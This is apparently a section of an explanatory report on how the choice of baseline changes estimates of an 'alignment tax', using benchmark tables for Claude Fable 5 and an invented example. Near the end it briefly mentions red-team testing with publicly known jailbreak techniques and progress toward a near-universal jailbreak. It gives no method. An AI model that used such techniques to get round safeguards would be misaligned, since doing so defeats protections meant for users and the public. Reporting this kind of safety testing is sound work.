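People who follow the policy disagree about how much it changed. The forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who pushed for the new version, points out that Anthropic had always said it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression of a binding promise. A critic commenting on the post's LessWrong copy calls the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". PC Gamer's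 *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who said unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its safeguard requirements in an area if another developer releases a system that has dangerous capabilities in that area but lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

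Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when it appeared. One problem is that the condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet once a rival has made a dangerous capability widely available. Another is that if several companies had the same clause, they could all loosen their safeguards while each stayed a little more protective than the least careful one. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework, so the clause may not last in this form.

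### A baseline that moves

Unlike a saved checkpoint, a competitor's product keeps changing, so the measured tax can change even when the aligned product doesn't. Suppose an aligned product stays the same and scores 75 all year. In January its best rival scores 78, so the tax is 3 points. In April the rival's maker adds cautious classifiers, the rival's score drops to 74, and the tax becomes −1. In September a third company launches a less restricted model that scores 80, and the tax rises to 5.

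Amodei wants to move the baseline towards safety through a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's safety methods and compete for people who value those methods. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. His evidence is his own experience, mostly in hiring, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. If he is right, the tax on Anthropic's products will fall as rivals accept similar performance losses, even if Anthropic's own loss stays the same. Clauses like OpenAI's could move the baseline away from safety.

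Companies often don't know what safety standards the baseline meets. OpenAI says it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that its pause in September 2026 had "a real competitive cost". That uncertainty would make it hard to confirm rigorously that a rival had released a system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic likewise expects it will often lack the information to tell which of its three situations applies.

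Both companies want common rules, which would protect careful developers from losing customers to careless ones. Suppose a rule lowers every company's score by 4 points. The gaps between products stay the same, so the competitor baseline shows no new tax, even though every customer now has a lower-scoring model. A government would need a different baseline to judge whether the rule is worth that loss, such as the same models without the measures the rule requires. The competitor baseline would show the loss only if customers could still buy from a company the rule didn't cover.

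Researchers can keep the baseline fixed by always using the same version of the competitor's product. The figures are then comparable from year to year, but they soon describe a choice that customers no longer have.

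## How far does the choice of baseline move the estimate?

The simplest way to see how much the baseline matters is to keep the aligned system and the test the same and change only the baseline. Published results for Claude Fable 5 allow this for some of the baselines, and an invented example can cover the rest.

### Fable 5 against several baselines

Fable 5 scored 84.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. Anthropic's summary of results also includes scores for Mythos 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

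| Baseline | Score | Fable 5's tax |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pretrained model | no score | |
| Helpful-only model | no score | |
| Same weights without the safeguards (Mythos 5) | 88.0 | 3.7 |
| Anthropic's previous product (Opus 4.8) | 82.7 | −1.6 |
| Competitor (GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex tool) | 83.4 | −0.9 |
| Competitor (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 70.7 | −13.6 |
| Pure-capability system | never built | |

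Fable 5's tax ranges from 3.7 to −13.6 points depending only on the baseline. Only the 3.7 comes from a comparison that isolates a safety measure. The −13.6 mainly reflects Gemini 3.1 Pro's weakness at this kind of work. Opus 4.8 is a sensible baseline for a customer considering an upgrade, but it also had alignment training, so the −1.6 doesn't measure the points lost to alignment. The raw and helpful-only rows are empty, even though Anthropic made both versions of the model and could have run the test on them.

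The tax estimate varies even more for the newer Fable 5.1, which scored 55.8 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. By Anthropic's figures, the model's tax is 5.1 points against Mythos 5.1, −3.5 against Claude Opus 5 and −18.5 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The same rival, tested differently

A baseline model's score can vary with the harness and with who runs the test. GPT-5.5 got its 83.4 in the Codex harness, but Fable 5 ran in mini-SWE-agent, where different testers got 81 and 83 for GPT-5.5. The official Terminal-Bench leaderboard and Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) have further results for both models, some from Terminus 2, a harness the Terminal-Bench team built.

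| Source of scores | Harness for Fable 5 | Harness for GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | mini-SWE-agent | Codex | 84.3 | 83.4 | −0.9 |
| Anthropic | mini-SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent, Anthropic's run | 84.3 | 83 | −1.3 |
| Anthropic | mini-SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent, maintainers' run | 84.3 | 81 | −3.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | Claude Code | Codex | 83.1 | 83.4 | 0.3 |
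| Terminal-Bench | Terminus 2 | Terminus 2 | 80.4 | 78.2 | −2.2 |
| Vals AI | Terminus 2 | Terminus 2 | 80.5 | 76.4 | −4.1 |
| Vals AI | Terminus 2 | Codex | 80.5 | 57.3 | −23.2 |

On the official leaderboard, the tax is 0.3 points when each model uses its own maker's tool and negative when both use Terminus 2. Each score on the leaderboard has an error of a little over 2 points, so the difference between two scores is uncertain by about 3, and neither sign is reliable. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports 83.8 for Fable 5 and 83.2 for GPT-5.5 with their makers' own tools, which changes the tax from 0.3 to −0.6.

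The −23.2 is almost certainly misleading. Vals AI's score for GPT-5.5 in Codex is 26 points below the leaderboard's score for the same model in the same tool, so the low score more likely reflects different settings than a lack of ability. Using the 57.3 without checking it would credit Fable 5 with a 23.2-point alignment bonus.

The tax is positive when the baseline is a newer rival model. In Vals AI's runs with Terminus 2, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.8 and GPT-6 Astra scored 87.3, so Fable 5's tax is 5.3 points against Sol and 6.8 against Astra.

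Changing the version of the test can also change the sign of the tax. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5's tax is 0.6 points on Terminal-Bench 3.0. On version 4.0, Fable 5 scores 44.5 and Sol scores 37.3 on the public leaderboard, so the tax is −7.2 points. Part of this change may come from the harness, because the scores on the later versions come from the makers' own tools.

The tester must also decide how to score a task that the safeguards interrupt. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 when Anthropic's older models could take over interrupted tasks, and 79.03% when every interrupted task counted as a failure. The safeguards interrupted 23 of 267 attempts, and the drop of 5.99 points corresponds to 16 attempts, so the system passed 16 of the 23 with the older models' help. Fable 5.1's tax against GPT-6 Astra is about 2 points with fallback to the older models,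 which suits a customer who has switched it on, and about 8 points if interruptions count as failures, which suits one who hasn't.

### An invented example with every row filled

Suppose a developer's finished product scores 65 on a test of legitimate requests, and the raw model it came from scores 40. The developer first trained the raw model into a helpful-only model, which scores 70. It saved a copy of this model just before harmlessness training, so the helpful-only model is also the earlier checkpoint. Harmlessness training lowered the score to 68, and the deployment safeguards then lowered it to 65. The best rival scores 66. People who know the company think that a system built purely for capability would have scored between 70 and 78.

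| Baseline | Score | Tax on the finished product |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pretrained model | 40 | −25 |
| Helpful-only model, the earlier checkpoint | 70 | 5 |
| Aligned weights without safeguards | 68 | 3 |
| Competitor's product | 66 | 1 |
| Pure-capability system | 70–78 | 5 to 13 |

A company spokesperson could truthfully report that alignment had improved the product by 25 points, and a critic using the same measured scores but a different baseline could argue that it had made the product 13 points worse.

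The gap between the estimates would look even larger in percentages. The raw-model tax of −25 points is −62.5% of the baseline's score, because the raw model scores only 40, while the 13-point tax is 16.7% of the other baseline's score of 78.

Repeating the test could reduce the chance error in the first four rows, but it wouldn't narrow the range in the last one. That range comes from different assumptions about how much the staff and computing power freed from alignment work would have improved on the helpful-only model, from nothing at the lower end to 8 points at the upper end.

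### Splitting the raw-model tax into steps

The raw-model tax is the sum of the taxes from each step between the raw model and the finished product:

$$(40-70) + (70-68) + (68-65) = -30 + 2 + 3 = -25$$

Training the model to follow instructions raised its score by 30 points, harmlessness training lowered it by 2 and the safeguards lowered it by 3. Measured against the raw model, the total tax is −25, which doesn't show either loss. If harmlessness training and the safeguards had together lowered the score by 30 points instead of 5, the finished product would still match the raw model, and the company could report a tax of zero.

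Better elicitation of the raw model changes only the measured gain from learning to follow instructions. If worked examples in the prompt raised the raw score from 40 to 60, that gain would shrink from 30 points to 10 and the total tax would become −5. The loss from restraint would still be 5 points.

A faulty helpful-only model causes a different error. Suppose it scores 67 because its training damaged it:

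$$(40-67) + (67-68) + (68-65) = -27 - 1 + 3 = -25$$

The total is still correct because the helpful-only score is added once and subtracted once. But harmlessness training now seems to have raised the score by one point when it actually lowered it by two, so a correct total is not evidence that the individual steps are correct.

The split can also depend on the order of the steps, because harmlessness training and the classifiers may both stop some of the same legitimate requests. Suppose the developer puts the classifiers around the helpful-only model and the score falls from 70 to 66. Measured in this order, the classifiers lower the score by 4 points and harmlessness training lowers it by only 1, though the total drop is still 5. A developer thinking of removing one of the two measures should test the product without that measure. In this example, removing the classifiers would raise the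 score by 3 points, and removing harmlessness training would raise it by 1.

The gap to the competitor can be split in a similar way:

$$(66-68) + (68-65) = -2 + 3 = 1$$

The product is 1 point behind its rival with its safeguards, but would be 2 points ahead without them. A manager who saw only the 1-point gap might decide to train a better model, when getting the classifiers to flag fewer harmless requests could be enough to catch up.

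### Which baseline suits which decision

| Decision | Suitable baseline | Tax in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to adopt an alignment technique, such as harmlessness training | A matched twin, or the best available substitute | 2, measured on the weights alone |
| How strict to make a classifier | The same weights without the classifier | 3 |
| Whether customers will leave | The best product they could buy instead | 1 |
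| What society gives up | A pure-capability system, given as a range | 5 to 13 |
| How much to spend on automated alignment research | A less aligned system doing the same research | Not covered; measure it in compute and time |

A developer choosing between two techniques doesn't need to agree with anyone on a baseline. If the resulting models are equally safe but one scores 68 and the other 66, the second technique's tax is 2 points higher whatever the baseline, because both scores are subtracted from the same number. The baseline matters when the choice is between a technique and nothing, or when two companies publish taxes measured from their own baselines, since different baselines don't cancel out.

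Anthropic says Fable 5's classifiers block a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless. The classifiers' threshold determines how wide this margin is. Suppose that out of 100,000 harmless sessions, a strict setting sends 5,000 to the fallback model and a looser one sends 2,000. If the main model would succeed in 80% of those sessions and the fallback model in 65%, the strict setting loses 750 successful sessions and the looser one 300. The developer has to weigh the 450 extra failures against the harmful requests that the looser setting would miss.

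The percentages that companies publish seldom allow this calculation. For example, Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of sessions for Fable 5 includes harmful requests as well as harmless ones. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports the company's claim that changes that came with the newer model cut false positives by 60%. That could be a fall from 10% of harmless requests to 4%, or from 1% to 0.4%, and the first would spare ten times as many harmless requests.

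When the estimate is used to judge competitive pressure, the aligned system should be the best product the company sells, which may not be the one with the strictest safeguards. In Vals AI's October 2026 results for Terminal-Bench 2.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 87.6, slightly ahead of GPT-6 Astra, and cost $0.50 per task against Astra's $1.34. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored about 2 points below Astra and cost $3.07 per task. Customers with this kind of work had good reason to leave Fable 5.1 but little reason to leave Anthropic, so comparing only Fable 5.1 with Astra would overstate the competitive pressure on the company.

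The competitor baseline is unsuitable for judging what society gives up, because it misses any loss that all companies share. The pure-capability baseline includes that loss, along with whatever the resources freed by skipping alignment work would have produced. Its wide range of estimates is a problem only if the decision depends on where in that range the true loss falls. A government that would accept a loss of 13 points for the added safety doesn't need a narrower estimate, but one that would accept no more than 8 does.

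**Automated alignment research.** In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike suggests that a tax of 10 times or even 100 times might be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research. Whether it is affordable depends on how much research is needed. If the research would take a share c of a new model's development cost without the tax, and the tax is T times that amount, the total share is

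$$c \times (1 + T)$$

In the case Leike works out, c is 1% and a tenfold tax brings the total to 11%. With the same c, a hundredfold tax brings the total to 101%, which more than doubles the cost of developing the model. If c were 0.1%, the hundredfold tax would bring the total to only 10.1%, which would be easier to accept. Leike also warns that the tax will compound if it is much higher for each new generation of models.

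Leike also considers a case in which researchers need to find a lasting solution only once. Success then depends on whether humanity can raise enough money for the research in time. Leike thinks the tax would matter little to the outcome unless the cost without it was already very close to the most humanity could raise. This is right for a small tax but not for the largest one he considers. Suppose the research would cost $1 billion without the tax and humanity could raise $50 billion. A tax of ten times that cost brings the total to $11 billion, which humanity could afford. A tax of a hundred times that cost brings it to $101 billion, which humanity couldn't afford, even though the original cost was only 2% of what it could raise.

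Both calculations assume that more compute can make up for the aligned system's weaker performance. This assumption may fail if the extra compute produces many more research ideas and nobody can tell which are good. Delay also matters, because Leike expects that society would have to slow or pause AI progress if alignment research fell behind. A developer should therefore compare both the compute and the time each system needs to produce a result that researchers trust.

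### What a report of an alignment tax should state

A reader needs five pieces of information to interpret an alignment tax. Fable 5's 3.7-point tax on Terminal-Bench 2.1 illustrates each one.

- **The baseline.** It is Mythos 5. The report should also date the aligned system, because Fable 5's safeguards changed after its launch. Anthropic later introduced a classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so the original 3.7 may not describe the product that programmers used afterwards.
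- **How the tester elicited the baseline's performance.** Both models ran in mini-SWE-agent at the "high" effort setting. Anthropic chose this harness partly because an earlier one, Terminus-2, caused 2.7 times as many timeouts at a higher effort setting.
- **The task.** The version number matters because, according to Snorkel AI, version 2.1 corrected faults in 28 of the 89 tasks from version 2.0. The report should also explain how it scored refusals. Here, Opus 4.8 finished the interrupted tasks.
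- **The safety level reached.** Anthropic says that one outside tester's harmful requests about cyberattacks got no compliance from Fable 5 in single exchanges, even with 30 publicly known techniques for getting around safeguards. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute did make some progress towards a technique that would work on almost any request. A rival with a smaller tax might simply have weaker safeguards.
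- **The costs left out.** The 3.7 points exclude any loss from harmlessness training, the computing power needed to run the classifiers, the staff time spent building them and any delay to the release.
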